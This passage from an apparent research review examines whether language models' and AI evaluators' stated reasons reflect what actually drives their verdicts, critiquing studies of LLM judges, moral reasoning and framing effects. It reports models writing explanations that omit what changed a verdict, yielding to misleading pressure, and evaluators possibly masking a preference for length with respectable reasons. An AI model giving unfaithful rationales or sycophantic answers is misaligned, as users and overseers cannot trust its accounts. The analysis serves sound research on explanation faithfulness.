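Some of that second discrepancy may come from the statistics. Many researchers counted an attribute as used only if its weight was statistically significant, and Beckstead shows that this test easily misses real influences. In one example with 30 cases and six attributes, it would miss a moderately important attribute 58 percent of the time. By this standard, seven livestock judges used about ten attributes of a pig when they rated 128 written descriptions, but only about one when they rated eight photographs twice, because sixteen ratings were too few to detect the others.

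Reilly and Doherty instead showed students the fitted weights of several people and asked them to pick out their own. In 1989, 7 of 11 students succeeded, and in 1992, 35 of 77 did. Reilly and Doherty suggested that people may have reasonable insight but not know how to express it as numbers. However, they had replaced every insignificant weight with a zero, and most of the students used the pattern of zeros to recognise their own list. Beckstead points out that a different threshold for significance would have changed the pattern, and perhaps the results.

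The most favourable evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that varied on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were almost as high without them (0.75 and 0.82).

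Morris and colleagues criticise the studies of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40 percent of their participants did so. The others used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute. Fitting a weighted sum to people who use shortcuts can make their accurate self-reports look wrong. Participants were worse at reporting which shortcuts they had used than at reporting their weights.

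The researchers also showed each participant's choices to observers and paid them for guessing that person's weights accurately. The participants' own reports were more accurate than the observers' guesses, so the participants probably knew something that their choices did not reveal. This is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's stocking survey, because people choosing a home intend to consider its size, while shoppers don't intend to choose stockings by their position on a table.

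### Fitted weights for 21 evaluators

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied policy capturing to AI evaluators in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 evaluators 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked for an overall verdict on each pair. In separate calls, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth or factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, which took 182.7 million calls.

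For each evaluator, they then fitted

Pr(chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the evaluator consistently picked A as having more of the attribute, −1 if it consistently picked B, and 0 if its answers were unclear or changed with the order. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

The attribute judgments predicted an average of 82.2 percent of an evaluator's own verdicts, with a range of 71.8 to 87.0 percent across evaluators. The fitted weights were stable when the researchers split the data in half, but they differed between evaluators, with an average correlation of 0.61. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. The weights that best match the labels also vary between datasets. The wordier answer had the preferred label 79 percent of the time in one dataset and 27 percent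 in another.

An evaluator's own attribute judgments predicted its verdicts hardly better than other evaluators' judgments did. When Cao and colleagues replaced each evaluator's judgments with the majority judgment of 19 evaluators, average accuracy was 82.0 percent. An evaluator's own judgments therefore add little information about its verdict, though the majority judgment is also less noisy, which may make up for some private information that it lacks.

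Replacing each evaluator's own weights with Qwen3.5-27B's also made little difference, and the formula still predicted 79.9 percent of verdicts. Different weights often favour the same answer, particularly when one answer is better in most respects.

Cao and colleagues conclude that evaluators largely agree about attributes but differ in their priorities. When two evaluators chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of attribute judgments. But this figure covers only the attributes on which both gave a consistent answer in both orders, about 22 percent of the total. With one order only, agreement was 69.5 percent. Agreement was also much lower for some important attributes, including factual accuracy. Different priorities probably explain some of the disagreements, but the evaluators may differ more in what they notice than the 85.9 percent figure suggests.

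### What happens when the prompt names the criteria

*JudgeProfile* tests whether naming criteria changes the weights that fit evaluators' verdicts, though it does not ask evaluators to state their weights. The researchers first fitted target weights to each dataset's labels. They then put the six attributes with the largest target weights into the prompt as a rubric and had four evaluators judge new pairs.

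In the table, accuracy is agreement with the labels. Alignment is the similarity between an evaluator's fitted weights and the target, where 100 is a perfect match. The last column shows how well the original attribute judgments predicted the evaluator's verdicts.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Alignment | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 → 66.83 | 58.89 → 54.20 | 77.10 → 74.20 |
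| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 → 68.14 | 60.46 → 74.26 | 80.18 → 76.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 → 73.33 | 51.21 → 71.53 | 84.58 → 81.99 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 → 68.07 | 69.89 → 71.87 | 79.38 → 76.17 |

Qwen3.5-4B became three points more accurate while its weights moved away from the target, so developers can't infer from a gain in accuracy that a model has adopted the intended priorities. A rubric that names six criteria doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other, and a prompt can improve verdicts in other ways, such as by making the model read more carefully.

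The fall in alignment doesn't show that Qwen3.5-4B ignored the criteria, because following them exactly could also have lowered it. The target covers all 87 attributes, but the model's prompt included only six. Cao and colleagues tested a formula that uses just those six, with weights refitted to the labels, and its alignment was 57.30, which is also below the model's starting point. Alignment rose for the other three evaluators.

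All four evaluators became harder to predict from their original attribute judgments. They may have begun to combine the attributes in a more complicated way, or the rubric may have changed how they judged the attributes. Asking them the attribute questions again with the rubric shown would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Models that report weights learned from examples

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) directly compared reported and fitted weights, using preferences they had trained into the models. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Every choice involved five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character,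 without including the weights in the training text.

The models learned the preferences well. Weights fitted to their new choices correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, to imagine making a choice and report their weights without choosing, so the models couldn't work out the weights by rereading their own choices.

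| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which never learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the practice, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and then tested them on the other half. Because the weights were random, learning the answer format could not have revealed the preferences of the remaining characters, such as how much Macbeth values high ceilings. The models must already have had usable information about these preferences, and practice helped them report it.

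Practice also improved the models' reports of preferences the researchers hadn't trained, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. The correlation between stated and fitted weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about Jean Valjean could guide both the choice and the report. Another model with the same practice might guess GPT-4o's weights just as well.

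These results are a good reason not to dismiss everything a model says about its priorities. But Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training may have produced both the models' choices and a separate tendency to describe those choices accurately. Later training could then change the choices without changing the reports.

The experiment also shows what models can report when asked for five particular weights, which may differ from what an evaluator volunteers in a rationale. An evaluator that favours long answers may have learned to write about accuracy instead, because accuracy is a more respectable reason. The models in the experiment had less reason to do this, since no random preference about ceilings is more respectable than another.

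### An audit of human graders

*Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) examined 400 grading records from ten tutors who marked 100 school essays. The tutors gave a mark for each of ten criteria, worth 40 marks in total, and cited passages in support. The researchers calculated how much of each grade its explanation supported, then removed either a criterion or a cited passage and calculated the support again.

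Removing an important criterion, such as description, lowered the support by about 25 percent on average. Removing passages barely changed it, and Talsania and colleagues conclude that tutors may cite passages mainly to justify grades they have already reached.

Their formula makes this result almost inevitable. For each criterion, it calculates

support = average over cited passages of (mark / maximum mark)

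Every passage cited under a criterion gets the same mark. If a tutor gives characters 4 out of 6 and cites three passages, the formula averages three copies of 4/6. Removing one passage leaves two copies, so the average stays the same. The average changes only if the tutor cited a single passage. Removing a whole criterion, by contrast, removes its contribution to the total. The results would have been the same even if every tutor had read the passages first and based each mark on them.

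Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their tests hold the grades fixed and don't identify what caused them. They also found that the number of passages tutors cited under each criterion explained only 16 percent of the variation in total scores. That isn't surprising, because tutors cite passages for faults as well as merits. One tutor, for example, cited four passages about characters and gave a third of the marks.

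The tutors had also said which criteria mattered most to them, but policy capturing can't test those statements using the tutors' totals. Each total is the sum of the ten marks, so regressing it on the marks would recover the addition rule whatever the tutor cared about. The researchers would need a separate overall grade, preferably one each tutor gave before marking the criteria.

### What an average weight leaves out

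Fitted weights are hard to interpret when attributes tend to occur together. In the example with 400 pairs, suppose the longer answer had always been the more accurate one. Only the first and last rows of the table would remain, and any two weights that add up to 0.45 would fit them equally well. If the evaluator stated that it used only accuracy, the record couldn't rule out that it used only length. The *JudgeProfile* list includes verbosity, elaboration, detail level and depth, which surely often occur together. Fitted weights can be stable across two halves of the data and still give the wrong weight to each attribute, because the same attributes occur together in both halves.

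Unrecorded attributes cause a similar problem. If experts' answers are longer and the evaluator favours answers labelled as an expert's, a regression that omits the label will attribute its effect to length. Morris and colleagues reduced such problems by varying the homes' attributes. Developers can do the same with answers, for example by shortening one without changing its claims.

Weights may also change from case to case. Suppose an evaluator considers only accuracy in medical questions and only warmth in questions about grief. If the questions are split evenly between the two, the fitted weights will be roughly equal. If the evaluator reports equal weights, its report will match the fitted weights but be wrong about every case. Cao and colleagues accept that a single set of weights per dataset can't capture such differences. Researchers can fit separate weights for each type of question,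 but they need enough verdicts of each type and have to guess which types matter.

Even a correctly stated weight may play no part in a particular verdict. Suppose an evaluator gives accuracy the most weight across thousands of pairs, then compares two equally accurate replies to a grieving man. It chooses the warmer one and writes that accuracy matters most. That principle correctly describes the evaluator's general priorities but can't explain this choice.

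## Moral explanations by language models and the verdicts they accompany

Someone can check an evaluator's claim that a program works by running it, but no similar test shows whether a man was wrong to put his father in a care home. Researchers who study moral verdicts have therefore examined the language of models' explanations, compared it with the language people use in theirs, and tested whether the verdicts stay the same after changes that shouldn't matter.

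### Models that write like moral philosophers

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. He sorted their reasons, not their choices, into six stages of moral development. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied his scheme to 13 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The models answered Heinz's dilemma and five others, including a trolley problem and a case about a broken promise. Another model assigned a stage to each of more than 600 answers.

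| Stage | What the reasons appeal to | Models' answers | Human adults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Abstract principles, such as a social contract | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | 5% |

So 86 percent of the models' answers were at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20 percent for people. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, had an average stage of 5.17. Averages for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61. Telling the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. (The figures don't quite fit together, since the shares in the table imply an overall average of 5.12 and the dilemma averages imply 5.44, but stages 5 and 6 dominate either way.)

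Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that training taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally leads people to talk that way.

### Can Kohlberg's stages support that conclusion?

The comparison with people is weak. One source that Kasat and colleagues cite for human norms is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. It recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so it can't show what stage anyone was at. Even with a perfect baseline, it would be unsurprising that models write differently from the average adult, because they have learned from a great deal of philosophy and developers have then trained them to give answers that people approve of.

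The study also can't show whether a model passes through stages, because it compares 13 finished models of different sizes. To see that, researchers would have to test the same model repeatedly during training.

The Kohlberg stages assigned to answers may partly measure prose style. Answers with denser content (correlation 0.61) and more complex sentences (0.55) tended to get higher stages. If a high stage mostly reflects polished writing, it isn't evidence of good or bad moral reasoning. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the highest stages closely resemble what developers reward, so their interpretation may be circular.

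Kohlberg's scheme also can't show whether a reason caused a verdict, because it classifies only what the reason appeals to. A person can think of a stage 6 reason after reaching a verdict just as easily as a stage 2 one.

### From uniform language to rationalization

Kasat and colleagues argue that a system which responds in the same way to different dilemmas isn't reasoning about them. But a constitutional judge can write every opinion in the language of rights and precedent and still decide each case on its merits. A colleague who decides by gut feeling could learn to write the same way, so we can't tell from uniform language alone whether a judge is reasoning about the cases.

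Two answers at the same stage can also reach opposite verdicts. One might say that Heinz should steal the drug because life matters more than property, and another that he shouldn't because citizens have agreed to be bound by fair laws. Kasat and colleagues report a consistency coefficient above 0.90 and conclude that the models' answers are logically indistinguishable. But their calculation treats models as the subjects and dilemmas as the raters, so a high value means that models that score higher than others on one dilemma also score higher on the rest, not that any model gives the same answer to all six.

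If a model writes that every person has equal dignity both when it diverts a trolley and when it refuses to, that principle can't explain why its verdicts differ. To find out whether models do this, researchers would have to record the specific principles in each answer and check whether they change when the verdict does.

Reasons that contradict the chosen action would be better evidence of rationalization. Kasat and colleagues also assigned stages to actions, and found that the stage of a model's reasons was associated with the stage of its action (Cramér's V was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions more typical of stage 3 or 4. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association, not how often reasons and actions differed in stage.

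It is also doubtful that an action by itself belongs to a stage of moral reasoning. Heinz might decide not to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he believes in the social contract, and a model that recommends not stealing for the second reason isn't contradicting itself. A better test would remove the choice from each answer and ask a second judge which action the remaining reasons support.

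### Changing how a dilemma is told

A more direct approach is to change the wording of a case and see whether the verdict changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict.

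| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (dilemmas on which three runs disagreed) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The narration, for example from first to third person | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions, which moved to the system message | 22.5% |

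Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way researchers ask for a verdict matters more than how the story is told. But the last two rows come from a sample of only 100 dilemmas, in which GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable, so the sample contains a larger share of close calls. Running the original instructions again on the same 100 dilemmas would show how many verdicts change even when the instructions stay the same.

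One of their cases shows how an explanation can leave out what changed the verdict. A man's girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asks for tea, he tries to talk her out of it, which upsets her. In the original version, he ends by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced this question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek wrote that he should have respected her autonomy.

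But he had treated her the same way in both versions. A model could reasonably judge a man more harshly for having no doubts about his behaviour, but then it should give that as its reason. Respect for autonomy supports the new verdict, but it would have supported that verdict equally well before the change. As in the experiments with hints, readers can see the problem with the explanation only by comparing the two versions.

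Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further and describe models' explanations in general as rationalizations fitted to the verdict, because the explanations' language shifts with the instructions. That doesn't follow, since the language would also shift if the models' real reasons did. The paper's own results suggest that the written reasons may affect verdicts, if writing the explanation first really changes a fifth of them.

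Whether a model explains itself before or after deciding can also affect which principles it cites. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 cases in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. They sorted the models' reasons into 16 kinds, eight about consequences, such as saving more lives or people with longer left to live, and eight about duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Reasons given before the decision tended to concern duties, while reasons given afterwards tended to concern consequences.

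A model that saves a boy instead of an old man could therefore cite the boy's vulnerability if it explains before giving its verdict, or his remaining years if it explains afterwards. Someone who read only one of these explanations would think the model's principles were more settled than they are. This difference doesn't show which explanation is faithful, if either is, because changing the order of explanation and verdict may also change how the model decides.

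### Pressure towards better and worse answers

Changing a verdict isn't always a fault, since a model should be willing to correct a mistake. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, who cite van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, tested whether models give way more readily when the pressure points towards the right answer. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from a benchmark called ETHICS, each with two options. They then added a note saying that experts or most people favoured one of the options. With different strengths of pressure and different instructions, this produced 972,000 answers. Their main measure is

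asymmetry = share of wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure / share of right answers abandoned under misleading pressure

A model that gives way equally often in both directions has an asymmetry of 1. The table shows averages for the nine models under strong pressure.

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before any pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40.2% | 36.8% |
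| Right answers abandoned | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Asymmetry | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models do not distinguish helpful from misleading pressure on moral questions, but the first row offers a much more mundane explanation. Suppose a coin toss had determined which moral answers count as right. Helpful pressure on a wrong answer and misleading pressure on a right one would then both be pressure to change the model's answer. Models would give way equally often in each case, and the asymmetry would be about 1 however good their moral judgment was.

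The models matched the labels no more often than they would have matched random ones. Even when at least seven of the nine models agreed on an answer, the published counts imply that answers matched the label only about 51 percent of the time. The models may have favoured the same position, such as option A, which was right for exactly half the questions. Something may also have gone wrong when the researchers converted the questions to two options. On a different selection of ETHICS cases, with new human labels, models of similar or greater ability have matched people's verdicts 79 to 89 percent of the time.

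Kim and Flanigan also find that asking for one or two sentences of reasoning increased the share of right moral answers the models abandoned, from 37.1 to 50.7 percent. Most of the rise came from one tiny model, Llama-3.2-1B, which went from 11.5 to 90.7 percent. Without it, the average rose only from about 40 to 46 percent. But GPT-4o's share also rose substantially, from 13.1 to 34.1 percent.

The researchers then had a model classify 500 pieces of reasoning from cases in which models gave in to misleading pressure. In about a third of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the right answer but the model chose the other one. This happened in only 16 percent of the moral cases. In 82 percent of the moral cases, the researchers think the pressure had influenced the reasoning itself. For example, after seeing a note about what most people chose, one model wrote that staying up late to help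 your boss is commonly accepted at work and therefore morally acceptable.

This may be another case of selection. A reader who saw only the reasoning would find a claim about workplace customs and no sign of pressure. But the label, which may be unreliable here, determined which reasoning counted as flawed, so the 82 percent could include some good arguments.

### Shared verdicts on different grounds

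Those higher rates of agreement on ETHICS cases come from *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), in which three people and seven models judged each of 500 selected cases. In the cases about everyday wrongs, duties and justice, they also chose their reasons from fixed lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

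They agreed much less about grounds. For the lists of principles, the researchers measured

overlap = principles that both chose / principles that either chose

If one person cites harm and honesty and another cites harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3.

| | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

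Machidon and colleagues emphasise the gap between people and models, but people differ from each other almost as much, especially about duties and excuses. If a model's agreement with a person were suspect because their reasons differed, most agreement between people would be suspect too. The leading models' agreement with one another is more unusual and may reflect similar training.

Some differences between the people and the models are systematic, though. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant", while the models most often chose "morally wrong". In one case, a driver is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" He replies that he isn't, because he stole the car. The people and the models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, whereas all the models called it morally wrong.

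Both descriptions of the stolen car are true, but they imply different verdicts in other cases. Someone who rejects excuses because they reveal wrongdoing should be more lenient when an irrelevant excuse reveals none. In another case, a man says he needn't walk the dog because he walked it yesterday. Several models rejected this excuse too and still called it morally wrong. Their verdicts fit the people's principle better than their own. The models may just be using "morally wrong" for any bad excuse, in which case the disagreement about grounds is partly verbal.

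An experimenter could separate these possibilities by varying whether the driver says he stole, borrowed or bought the car. How he got the car doesn't affect whether he has to pay. If a model is more lenient when he says he borrowed or bought it than when he says he stole it, wrongdoing is influencing its verdict.

Machidon and colleagues are careful to say that stated grounds aren't evidence of what caused a verdict.

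### Giving a model values to reason with

In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested whether models judge better when told how to reason. They gave 12 open models moral questions from four labelled datasets and compared several kinds of reasoning instructions with asking only for a verdict.

| Instructions | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reason before the verdict | 3.6 points |
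| Reason with stated values and an ethical theory | 3.7 points |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 points |

All three kinds of instructions helped, so structure can improve moral verdicts, at least as measured against the labels. The stated values contributed very little. The researchers combined Schwartz's ten universal values with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and duties within relationships. They had picked this pair from 32 combinations because it did best on the same datasets, yet it gained only 0.1 points more than asking for reasons. The first-principles instructions, which named no values, did much better.

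The study measures how accurate the verdicts are, not whether they depend on the stated values. In the initial comparison, which used two models, instructions combining Schwartz's values with care ethics averaged 62.7 percent accuracy. Instructions combining a different list of values with deontology, which emphasises rules and duties, averaged 62.3 percent. The two sets of instructions may have led to mostly the same verdicts, which would mean that the ethical theory hardly mattered, or to many different verdicts that were right about equally often.

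The researchers could distinguish these by counting how often the verdicts differ and checking whether they differ as the theories imply. Suppose a man falsely tells his dying mother that her estranged son has forgiven her. A strict rule against lying forbids this, while care ethics may permit it. A model that gives the same verdict under both instructions and quotes whichever theory it was given would be rationalizing.

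### What readers find convincing

Readers' ratings can show that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, collected justifications from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, now very old. New participants then guessed who had written each justification and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source 64 percent of the time for one model's set and 71 percent for the other's.

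Participants agreed more with the models than with people on the hardest dilemmas, such as the footbridge case. But the agreement score combined the yes-or-no verdict with the justification. On these dilemmas, the newer model was less willing than people to sacrifice someone, so participants may have preferred its verdicts rather than its reasons. Participants also agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had.

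In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues showed US adults ten pairs of moral explanations, each with one by a person and one by a model, as if people had written them all. Participants rated the models' explanations as more virtuous. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes such ratings to the models' style.

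### From consistent verdicts to real principles

Consistent verdicts don't show that a model is following principles. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96 percent of the Reddit dilemmas. Yet on the smaller sample, it changed 39 percent of its verdicts when the same instructions moved to the system message. Even allowing for the harder cases in that sample, consistency across runs was clearly a poor guide to whether its verdicts would stay the same when something irrelevant changed.

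*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which larger models, given the Moral Machine's dilemmas, broadly shared people's preferences but applied them more consistently, almost without exception. If 60 percent of people would save the younger of two pedestrians, such a model might do so nearly every time. The model could be following a principle about age, or training could have turned a common answer into a fixed one.

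Verdicts that stay the same under irrelevant changes are better evidence that a model's stated principles are its reasons, but a bad habit can produce equally stable verdicts. Suppose a model always blames whoever shouted. In most stories, that person has also done something wrong, so the model's verdicts will usually fit a principle such as keeping promises or respecting other people's choices. The verdicts will be the same in the first and third person, and the model can write a sensible explanation for nearly all of them.

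An experimenter has to change the promise to find out whether promises affect this model's verdicts. In one version, a woman who shouted at her brother had promised to drive him to the airport and didn't turn up. In another, she had never promised, and he only assumed she would come. If she gets equal blame in both versions but none in a third where she speaks quietly instead of shouting, the model's verdict depends on the shouting, even if its explanation is entirely about broken promises.
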